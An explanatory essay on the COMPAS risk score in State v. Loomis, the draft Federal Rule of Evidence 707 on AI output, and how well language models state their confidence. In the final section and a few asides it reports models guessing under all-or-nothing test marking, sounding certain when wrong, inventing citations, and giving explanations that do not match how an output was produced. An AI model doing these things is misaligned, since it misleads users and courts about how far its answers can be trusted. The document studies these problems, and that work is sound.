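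The court replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. This only partly answers his objection, since a defendant who confirms that he has 12 arrests still can't tell whether the program gives them too much weight. The court thought that sentences would remain individual as long as judges also considered other factors, and that including gender made the scores more accurate. It did not decide whether COMPAS would pass the *Daubert* test, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

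The court set three limits. A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must list these limits, along with five warnings:

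| Warning | What a judge could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Northpointe has not disclosed how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores. | Check the answers that went into the score, but not the calculation. |
| The scores rest on group data and can identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual. | Look for facts about this defendant that the program didn't consider. |
| Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. | Be more sceptical of a high score for a minority defendant, without knowing how much more. |
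| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study validating it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change. | Ask whether a local study now exists. |
| Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. | Use the score to set the conditions of supervision, not the length of a prison term. |

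The last of these is the easiest to follow, because it tells the judge which decisions the score suits. The others mostly give reasons to doubt the score without saying what to do about that doubt. The court did say that officials should update the list as evidence appears. For example, once someone completes a study in Wisconsin, officials could remove the warning about the state or explain the results.

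### How much should a judge discount the score?

*State v. Loomis*, a 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicted that the warnings would not work, chiefly because they encourage judges to be sceptical without specifying how sceptical to be. The five warnings are also worded identically for every defendant, whether the score is two or ten, and none of them gives the chance that the defendant's score is wrong.

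Suppose that 60 percent of people with a certain score reoffend nationally (an invented figure), and that a judge will consider probation only if the risk is below 50 percent. If the Wisconsin figure is 45 percent, a judge who relies on the national one will rule out probation by mistake. If it is 75 percent, the national figure understates the risk. The warning that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin is accurate in both cases, but the judge can't tell from it which way to adjust.

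The warning about minority offenders is harder still to apply. The court cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants in a Florida county as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed it. Part of the difficulty is that a score can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another, as these invented figures for 100 people in each group show:

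| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated high risk | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, reoffend | 42 (70%) | 21 (70%) |
| Rated low risk | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, reoffend | 8 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| People who don't reoffend but were rated high risk | 18 of 50 (36%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

A "high" rating means a 70 percent risk in both groups, so a judge who wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend has no reason to discount it for group A. Yet people in group A who would have stayed out of trouble are more than twice as likely to get that rating. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that no tool can satisfy every measure of fairness at once unless the groups reoffend at the same rate, apart from some highly unusual cases. A judge told only that studies "have raised questions" can't tell whether the problem is that the score is wrong about this defendant or that its errors fall unequally. (Some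 studies cited by the court did find that COMPAS predicted less well for black offenders, which would be a reason to trust the score less.)

The warning about group data applies equally to a judge's own experience of past offenders, so it gives no reason to prefer the judge's intuition to the score. It is still a good reminder to look for unusual facts.

Researchers can supply some of the missing numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in larger studies of sentencing tools, the area under the curve, a measure of discrimination, ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. This is roughly how often a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. But very few studies report calibration, so a judge often can't learn what share of people with a given score go on to reoffend.

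Even a judge who had these figures might not know how to use them. Justice Abrahamson admitted in a separate opinion that the Supreme Court had struggled to understand COMPAS. It repeatedly asked the lawyers at the hearing how the tool worked and got few answers. It had also refused Northpointe's offer of a brief, although she wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

### The case for the warnings

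The court's best defence is that the warnings come with limits on how judges may use the score. Sentencing someone solely because of a COMPAS score is a legal error that a higher court can correct. The judge must give other reasons for the sentence, and the defence lawyer can quote the warnings when arguing against the score. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote in her own opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

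That line is difficult to apply. A score that never changes a decision is of little use to the judge, but if it changes the outcome of a close case, it has been the deciding factor in that case. The court also approved using COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to reconcile with its rule that the score may not determine whether someone goes to prison.

The requirement for independent reasons is also weaker than it looks. Loomis's judge pointed to his criminal history and his failures under supervision, and said the high score reinforced them. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, and its questions covered Loomis's arrests on probation and returns to custody from parole. The score and the judge's reasons agreed partly because they drew on the same facts, so the score added little independent support.

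The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had given the score "little or no weight", although he had not seen the five warnings. In a case like this, any judge can truthfully cite a serious crime and a long record, so an appeal court will rarely be able to tell whether the score made a difference. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular sentence. That requirement would at least have been harder to meet with standard wording. *Algorithmic Injustice*, another law journal article, argues that the court misapplied precedent by allowing the score at all.

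State legislatures were mostly encouraging judges to use such scores. By 2016, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider them, and Ohio and Pennsylvania had also provided for their use in sentencing. An online appendix by Stevenson and Doleac (2023) lists Alabama, Idaho and Oregon among the states that used some form of risk assessment at sentencing.

### A direct test of the warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants received a machine's prediction, with or without the warnings, to help them decide whether to grant bail.

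The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. One likely reason the decisions stayed the same is that bail, like a verdict, is a yes-or-no decision, so a modest change in someone's estimate often doesn't change it.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to improve the warnings. Plainer language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate machine predictions are. Combining strong graphical warnings, feedback and rewards for correct answers did make people follow the advice less, but they became less likely to follow it when it was closer to the truth, which is worse than no effect.

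The participants were not judges, who have more experience and must defend their decisions, and the task was bail, not sentencing. Still, the results are a serious problem for the court's approach. They also weaken the case for adding an error rate to the court's list of warnings, though a general statement about accuracy differs from the record for people with this defendant's score.

### What judges do with risk scores

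The best evidence on real decisions comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. The judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit, and saw the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The assessment is a simpler score than COMPAS. It uses age and criminal history and comes with a recommendation. The percentages below come from the published counts.

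| The tool's recommendation | Judge set cash bail without seeing it | Judge set cash bail after seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| release without a deposit | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| all cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Seeing the recommendation moved decisions towards it in both directions, raising agreement with the tool from 70 to 76 percent. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the decisions' accuracy. Researchers normally struggle to measure accuracy because they can't see what people in jail would have done if released. Randomisation helps because both halves should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released without a deposit. If the tool had helped judges set cash bail for more of those people, fewer would have been released without a deposit and gone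 on to offend. Following the tool in every case would have been worse than the judges' own decisions, partly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

Evidence from Virginia, which introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, is similar. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but often departed from its recommendations. They detected no gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the study reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

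The *Harvard Law Review* comment warned that judges would find it hard to go against a risk score. More recent work suggests that they often do. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence doesn't point to over-reliance, though most of it comes from a few tools and places in the United States.

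Advice can have a much larger effect if it includes a recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky, where bail judges already received risk scores. In June 2011 the state began recommending that they not set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how it calculated the scores. Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off, probably because judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if the defendant reoffends. Warnings about a score's accuracy don't address that motive, but Wisconsin's rule that judges must give their own reasons might, because it makes blaming the program harder.

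It is unclear whether judges should be more sceptical. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines bail judges in one American city who overrode an algorithm. About 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of relevant information it lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct.

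In Dane County, by contrast, the judges outperformed the tool. The results probably differ because the two places had different tools and judges. A warning that made judges override the score more often could therefore improve decisions in one place and worsen them in the other. To avoid that, a warning would have to help judges recognise when the score is likely to be wrong, but Wisconsin's five warnings each do little more than prompt judges to look for such cases.

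## The draft federal rule on AI output offered without an expert

The rules of evidence apply at trial, although they did not apply to the COMPAS score at Loomis's sentencing. Even at trial, a party can sometimes avoid Rule 702's reliability test by presenting a computer's conclusion without calling an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafted the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, began studying this problem that year. It released a draft Rule 707 in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026, but it may now abandon the project.

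### The gap in Rule 702

Suppose police run a photograph from a shop's security camera through facial recognition software, and it picks out the defendant. If an expert on the software testifies to the match, the prosecution must satisfy Rule 702. If the officer who ran the search testifies instead, the rule may not apply, because the officer isn't giving an expert opinion. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, describes such a witness as someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. A party may not need a witness at all, since Rule 902(13) lets someone certify in writing that a record came from a particular computer process.

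The party must still authenticate the output by showing that it is what the party claims. One way is to show that the process "produces an accurate result". This resembles a reliability test, but the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that the process does so, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not".

In a memo that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published before its May meeting, Capra, the committee's chief drafter, uses *United States v. Gafford* (2025) to show how little this can require. A woman whose mail had gone missing tested an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, by posting it to her brother, and it arrived. She then posted it to herself and tracked it to Gafford's home. An appeals court accepted her evidence although she couldn't explain how the device worked. That seems sensible for an AirTag, which reports a location, but an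 officer could lay much the same foundation for a facial recognition match.

Some judges demand more. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages with only a general certificate of authenticity. Defence experts thought AI had probably helped create the spreadsheets, and the judge refused to admit them without further proof of accuracy. Capra thinks the judge may have stretched the authentication rules, which are not about reliability, because no other rule covered the problem.

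The idea for Rule 707 came from Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley. She is concerned with cases where a computer does most or all of the analysis and the human witness contributes no specialised knowledge. A human expert who testified to the same conclusion would have to satisfy Rule 702, so a party can avoid that scrutiny by leaving out the expert. This gives parties a perverse incentive to call a witness who doesn't understand the program, since they may then have to prove less about it.

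### Experts who rely on AI

Calling an expert doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the AI's output. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, even a specialist in AI and misinformation failed to notice that a language model had invented articles cited in his declaration. A wrong damages estimate or a false match would be much harder to spot than an invented article, which anyone can search for.

An expert gives the judge someone to question. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about a trust, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to check his calculation of damages. He couldn't remember what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. The judge tried Copilot and got a different figure each time, and its output included advice to have experts verify its calculations before using them in court. The judge found no evidence that Copilot was reliable.

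In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), by contrast, a judge admitted the opinion of an engineer who had asked ChatGPT to confirm his view that a splitting maul, a heavy axe, was defectively designed. The engineer had already finished his report, which was based on his own analysis and decades of experience. ChatGPT's agreement was weak support because language models tend to agree with their users, but his opinion didn't depend on it.

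Capra argues that if an expert must show that an AI tool is reliable before relying on it, a party that offers the tool's output without an expert should have to show the same.

### The 2025 text and the 2026 redraft

Both versions apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. They hold that output to Rule 702's four requirements and its "more likely than not" standard.

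| | Text released in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence covered | "machine-generated evidence" | "a product of artificial intelligence" |
| Exception | "simple scientific instruments" | facts that courts accept without proof |
| Is an expert needed to show reliability? | not in the rule itself; in November 2025 the committee added a warning to its note that reliability would be hard to show without one | "ordinarily" yes; other proof only "in exceptional circumstances" |
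| Notice to the other side | mentioned only in the note | required, early enough for a fair chance to respond |

The distances that Google Maps gives are an example of the new exception, because courts already accept them without proof.

The committee considered two stricter versions of the redraft. One would always have required an expert to convince the judge that the AI was reliable. The other would also have required an expert at trial, where the opposing lawyer could cross-examine them. Members preferred the more flexible redraft, partly because good validation studies might one day make an expert unnecessary.

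The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had argued that only an expert could lay the foundation. It pointed out that nobody can cross-examine a document, and that the documents about a police tool often come from the company that sells it. This is a good reason to keep the exception narrow. A study by researchers with no stake in the product would be much stronger evidence than the vendor's own tests.

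Even when an expert is required, the redraft could let jurors receive the program's conclusion without the expert there to explain its limits. The expert's job is to convince the judge, and Roth assumed that a written statement might be enough for that.

### The tests in the draft note

The 2025 note gave judges two main factors to consider: the data behind the output and how well the system had been validated. After the public comments, the committee added independent evaluation, disclosure to the opposing party and the system's records.

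Judges should consider whether the training data represent the kind of people involved in the case and whether the other inputs were adequate. *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025) shows why the inputs matter. A man sued the St. Louis police after they arrested and jailed him, largely because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The software had searched a database made up mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets. However well it compared faces, it could only return people in that database.

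An AI system must have been validated in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons (an invented figure). A border officer who compares one traveller with one passport photograph is very unlikely to get a false match. Police who compare one photograph with 500,000 faces should expect about five false matches, and the culprit may not be in the database. A study of passport checks would be a poor guide to the police search, even if both used the same software.

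The judge should also find out what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The expert in *Weber* would have done badly on this test. The test is harder to apply to language models because they can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the New York City Bar Association asked whether courts would treat this variation as inherently unreliable. Variation shouldn't automatically rule a model out, since answers can differ in wording and still agree on the point that matters. But a party that runs a prompt ten times and shows the court only its favourite answer is hiding important evidence.

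The tests on independent evaluation and disclosure follow Roth's suggestions. Judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the other side and outside researchers can access it, for example through a research licence. They should also consider whether the other side has received the kind of information about the method that a human expert would have to disclose. Northpointe's secret formula for COMPAS would have counted against the system under these tests.

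The committee mentions a "low rate of error" but doesn't say how low it should be or how to count cases in which a program gives no answer. Counting cases with no answer differently moved the false positive rate in Baldwin's firearms study from 1 percent to 35 percent.

### Systems that nobody can explain

Some AI systems reach results that even their developers can't explain. The committee's note attributes this to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself", which is misleading. In a typical modern system, developers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the training examples. Developers can inspect these numbers, but nobody can easily tell from them why the system reached a particular result.

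The note advises judges to usually exclude the output of an unexplainable system. A party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by proving, for example with validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. The committee compares this to the requirement under Rule 702 that experts who rely on experience explain why that experience leads to a reliable conclusion.

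Legal scholars disagree about whether testing is enough. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, whose 2024 article Capra's memo quotes, think *Daubert* forbids admitting a neural network's "match" without seeing how the network reached it. They describe a program that learned to tell pictures of huskies from pictures of wolves by looking for snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would presumably have failed when one animal appeared against the other's usual background.

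Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney argued in 2025 that good independent testing could make up for the lack of an explanation. They borrowed a question from two AI textbook authors, who asked whether you would rather fly in an experimental aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe or in one that has safely completed 100 flights. But they found that tests good enough for *Daubert* did not yet seem to exist for generative AI.

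Most people would choose the second aircraft, but 100 flights is a small test. An aircraft with a 3 percent chance of crashing on each flight would still complete 100 in a row about 5 percent of the time. A program that made no errors in 100 test cases could likewise have an error rate of 3 percent. The committee is right to allow testing in place of an explanation, because people also struggle to explain how they recognise a face. But the tests must be large and varied enough to expose a program that is only detecting snow.

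### Cross-examination and the limiting instruction

The committee's main worry about admitted AI output is that nobody can cross-examine it. The other side could still call its own expert, introduce reports and data, or show that the system had given inconsistent answers. "But in the end," the committee writes, "the inability to cross-examine is a concern."

Roth points out that many AI systems can now answer questions, so in one sense a lawyer could cross-examine them. The answers might not reveal much, because a language model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that doesn't match how it produced the output.

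As a remedy, the committee suggests that judges consider giving a limiting instruction, telling jurors that such evidence is subject to error and that they should not assume it is reliable simply because a machine produced it. The earlier note included "or unreliable" after "reliable", but the redraft drops those words, so jurors would hear a warning only against trusting the machine too much.

The proposed jury instruction is probably the weakest part of the draft. Special instructions made no difference in LaBat's fingerprint experiment, and when Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested Wisconsin's warnings, they did not change people's bail decisions. The proposed instruction has the same fault as those warnings, because "subject to error" applies equally to a program that is wrong one time in ten and one that is wrong one time in a million. Jurors would learn more from the program's error rate in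 comparable cases, which the party offering the output would often have had to give the judge already.

### Objections to the rule

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received 59 written comments on the 2025 text. Of these, only three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The most common complaint was that the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. Lawyers feared they would have to prove the reliability of emails, faxes and dashcam videos. Capra replied that none of these would be expert testimony if it came from a person, so the rule would not have covered them. He still recommended changing the term, partly to reassure careless readers.

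The New York City Bar suggested distinguishing machines that measure from those that draw inferences. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave an example. Police use a tool called Cellebrite to copy the contents of a phone, and she accepted that a plain copy may need no expert. If police then feed the data into an AI tool that identifies patterns or infers relationships, the result is much closer to an expert's opinion.

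Roth worried that the term "artificial intelligence" might be too narrow because it could leave out ordinary software that calculates blood alcohol levels. She suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her term seems better because the risk to jurors comes from an unchecked conclusion, whatever software produced it.

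Another objection, made by the Washington Legal Foundation in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), was that the draft's aims were laudable but its text would "open the door" to more unreliable testimony. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this" and that the rule would only add a requirement. She is right about the current law, but a lawyer who had never thought of leaving out the expert might have taken the 2025 text as permission. The redraft largely addresses this risk by making an expert the norm.

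Some groups wanted separate standards for AI. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, wanted judges to focus on factors such as training data, independent testing and errors in the particular run. Capra objected that judges would then apply different standards to the same program depending on whether an expert relied on it. The committee put the specific tests in the note, which is a reasonable compromise, though judges would be freer to ignore them there.

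The Justice Department, which had also opposed the clause against overstatement, said it would rather have no Rule 707. It argued that existing rules were enough, including Rule 403, which lets judges exclude evidence that is unfairly prejudicial or confusing. But Capra cites several appeals court decisions holding that judges applying Rule 403 must assume the jury will believe the evidence, so they can't use the rule to exclude evidence as unreliable. The Department also pointed to Rule 611(a), which covers how lawyers present evidence. Capra had once collected 25 kinds of action that judges had taken under that rule, and none of them was excluding unreliable evidence.

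The Department's stronger argument was that the rule was premature. It saw no demonstrated need for the rule, only "a handful of anecdotal cases and theoretical academic papers." The Federal Magistrate Judges Association also preferred to wait and see what problems arose.

### The case for acting now

Of the commenters who discussed timing, 24 thought a rule was needed now and 12 thought it was too early. The disagreement partly reflects the kind of law people practise. Some civil lawyers had never seen AI evidence offered without an expert, but defence lawyers said it was already happening in criminal cases. The ACLU reported that prosecutors often call police officers who used a tool as they were trained to but don't know how it works. Owens said investigators and record-keepers were increasingly introducing the output of systems they couldn't explain.

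Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since prosecutors would have to prove that their tools work and defenders would gain a way to challenge them. But a shortage of published cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. A defence lawyer who doesn't know that AI produced a document has no reason to object, and judges seldom write opinions about evidence that nobody challenged. A notice requirement would help show how common the practice is.

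The New York City Bar also thought the time was right, because such evidence was becoming more complex and jurors might accept it uncritically. The slow pace of rulemaking strengthens this argument, since even if the committee had published the redraft in the summer of 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 2028.

### From the May meeting to November 2026

On 7 May 2026, the committee unanimously agreed to study the redraft further rather than publish it for comment. The Standing Committee, which oversees this work, had no proposal to approve when it met on 3 and 4 June, because Furman's report to that meeting listed Rule 707 for information only.

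The committee planned to consult technology experts and practising lawyers at a symposium that autumn about both this draft rule and another on deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made forgeries. Furman acknowledged that this would mean another year's delay. The committee scheduled its autumn meeting for Boston in October, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes the purpose of the symposium as deciding whether the two rules were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

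By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The obstacles included the burden on lawyers, technology that changes faster than rules can be written, and the difficulty of defining AI. This makes adoption in the near future look unlikely, though it is not a formal decision to drop the rule.

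*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) highly recommends another way to close the gap, proposed by Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the rule against hearsay would normally keep that testimony out. Bellin would extend the rule to statements by AI and use its existing framework to decide which ones to admit. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't currently apply to AI, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court.

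Ontario is going ahead with its own rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted them and expected to release the text in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

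## How accurately language models state their confidence

Even from a good validation study, a judge learns only how often an AI system is wrong overall. Someone who asks a language model about one contract or one patient also needs to know how far to trust that particular answer. A language model can attach a confidence level to every answer it gives, and researchers can check those levels against known answers far more easily than they can check an expert witness's confidence. The best recent models do fairly well on these checks. Other models give near-certain confidence levels for almost all their answers, including the wrong ones.

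### Four ways to get a confidence estimate

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. These **token probabilities** are the cheapest source of an estimate. Researchers can combine them across a whole answer, or ask the model whether its answer is true and look up the probability it gives to the word "true". But token probabilities partly reflect the choice of words. A model may divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", and so look unsure, although both name the same diagnosis. Companies that sell access to their models also usually hide the probabilities, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*

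**Agreement across repeated samples** avoids both problems. A researcher asks the same question 10 or 20 times and counts how many answers have the same meaning. If eight out of ten name the same drug, the agreement is 80 percent. Many papers call this figure the model's *internal confidence*. The method multiplies the computation needed for each question, and it can't detect a consistent mistake, because a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time.

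The researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 100. This needs only one answer, but models tend to reuse a few high figures. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found that GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 mostly gave figures such as 85, 90 and 95 percent.

Most users never ask for a number, so they see hedging words such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". To measure calibration from these words, researchers have to convert them into numbers. Tao and colleagues paid online workers to rate 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small program to reproduce the ratings. They point out that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30 percent or 70 percent. But they kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings, discarding those far from the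 average, so their scores understate how ambiguous the words are.

### Computing calibration error

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

calibration error = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

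Here is an invented set of 100 answers:

| Average confidence in band | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points |

The calibration error is (0.5 × 15) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.2 × 5) = 11.5 percentage points, which papers write as 0.115. The model was overconfident in the top two bands and underconfident in the third, but the formula uses only the size of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out. The result depends on how the answers are divided into bands, and if all 100 were in one band, the error would be only 9.5 points.

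Calibration error doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure that with the area under the curve (AUC), as they do for risk scores like COMPAS. Here the AUC is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. If every answer in the table has its band's average confidence, the AUC is 0.59, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Relabelling the three confidence levels as 80, 70 and 65 percent would remove the calibration error but leave the AUC at 0.59.

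The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose the true chance of being right is q. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the model gets its best expected score by stating p = q. Overstating or understating its confidence makes its expected score worse.

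### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to guess. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, so they end up favouring versions that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth might give only partial credit. Firearms examiners in validation studies had an incentive to abstain instead, because an answer of "inconclusive" could not count against them.

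Guessing matters because some gaps in a model's knowledge are unavoidable. In *pretraining*, the first stage of development, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can learn one only if it appears in that text. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a calibrated model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. It could avoid those errors by declining to answer, but later training on tests with all-or-nothing marking discourages that. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and less well calibrated afterwards.

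Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, and therefore p > t. Answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. (The paper gives 2 for 75 percent, which seems to be a slip.)

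OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Both models have since been replaced. The last two rows below apply the proposed penalties to the summary's figures.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
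| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a 50% threshold | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a 90% threshold | −212 | −651 |

Under ordinary marking, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model despite making almost three times as many errors. With any of the penalties, it scores far lower, and both models would have scored higher by abstaining every time. They might have abstained more if the instructions had announced a penalty.

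The argument about incentives is convincing, but the remedy needs testing. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A threshold also helps only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. If a model treats its answers as 95 percent certain when they are 80 percent accurate, it will keep answering under a 90 percent threshold and lose points on average. New marking also wouldn't remove every reason for overconfidence, because developers train models on people's ratings of answers too, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

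### Whether hedging words track internal confidence

A model that guesses can still warn the user in words. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 16 models did so on ten sets of questions, ranging from trivia to mathematics and science. Another model judged how certain each claim sounded, and the researchers compared this with the tested model's internal confidence, which they measured by sampling its answers repeatedly. Each claim's score is 1 minus the gap between the two, so a claim that sounds 95 percent certain but agrees with only 40 percent of the repeated answers scores 0.45. The researchers averaged the scores so that each level of internal confidence counted equally. A perfect match scores 1, and a model whose wording is unrelated to its internal confidence scores about 0.5.

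Without special instructions, the models' scores averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and the models mostly sounded certain regardless of their internal confidence. Asking them to express uncertainty, with the best of four wordings for each set of questions, raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Longer instructions that told a model to reflect on its own confidence improved scores by up to 61 percent. Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy sometimes lowered scores. Two of them cut GPT-4o-mini's score on one set of trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. The models in this study are now old, and developers have replaced the commercial ones.

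Tao and colleagues compared hedging with accuracy instead, using somewhat newer models that have also since been replaced. These are their results on SimpleQA:

| Model | Calibration error: plain question | Calibration error: told to hedge | AUC: plain question | AUC: told to hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
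| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Adding one instruction made Claude Sonnet 4's hedges informative but barely improved GPT-5's. GPT-5 did better when the models stated their confidence as numbers, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The best way to get a confidence estimate therefore depends on the model, and a method that works for one version may fail for the next. Tao's team left abstentions out of the calibration error but counted them as zero confidence in the AUC, so a model that often declines to answer can get a higher AUC without its hedges improving.

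A model might also use hedging words in its own way. If it always wrote "perhaps" when its internal confidence was 90 percent, a user who learned the habit could still rely on the word. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used hedging phrases this consistently across 11 sets of questions. They calculated a model's average internal confidence when it used each phrase on one group of questions, then measured how far that average was from its internal confidence when it used the phrase elsewhere.

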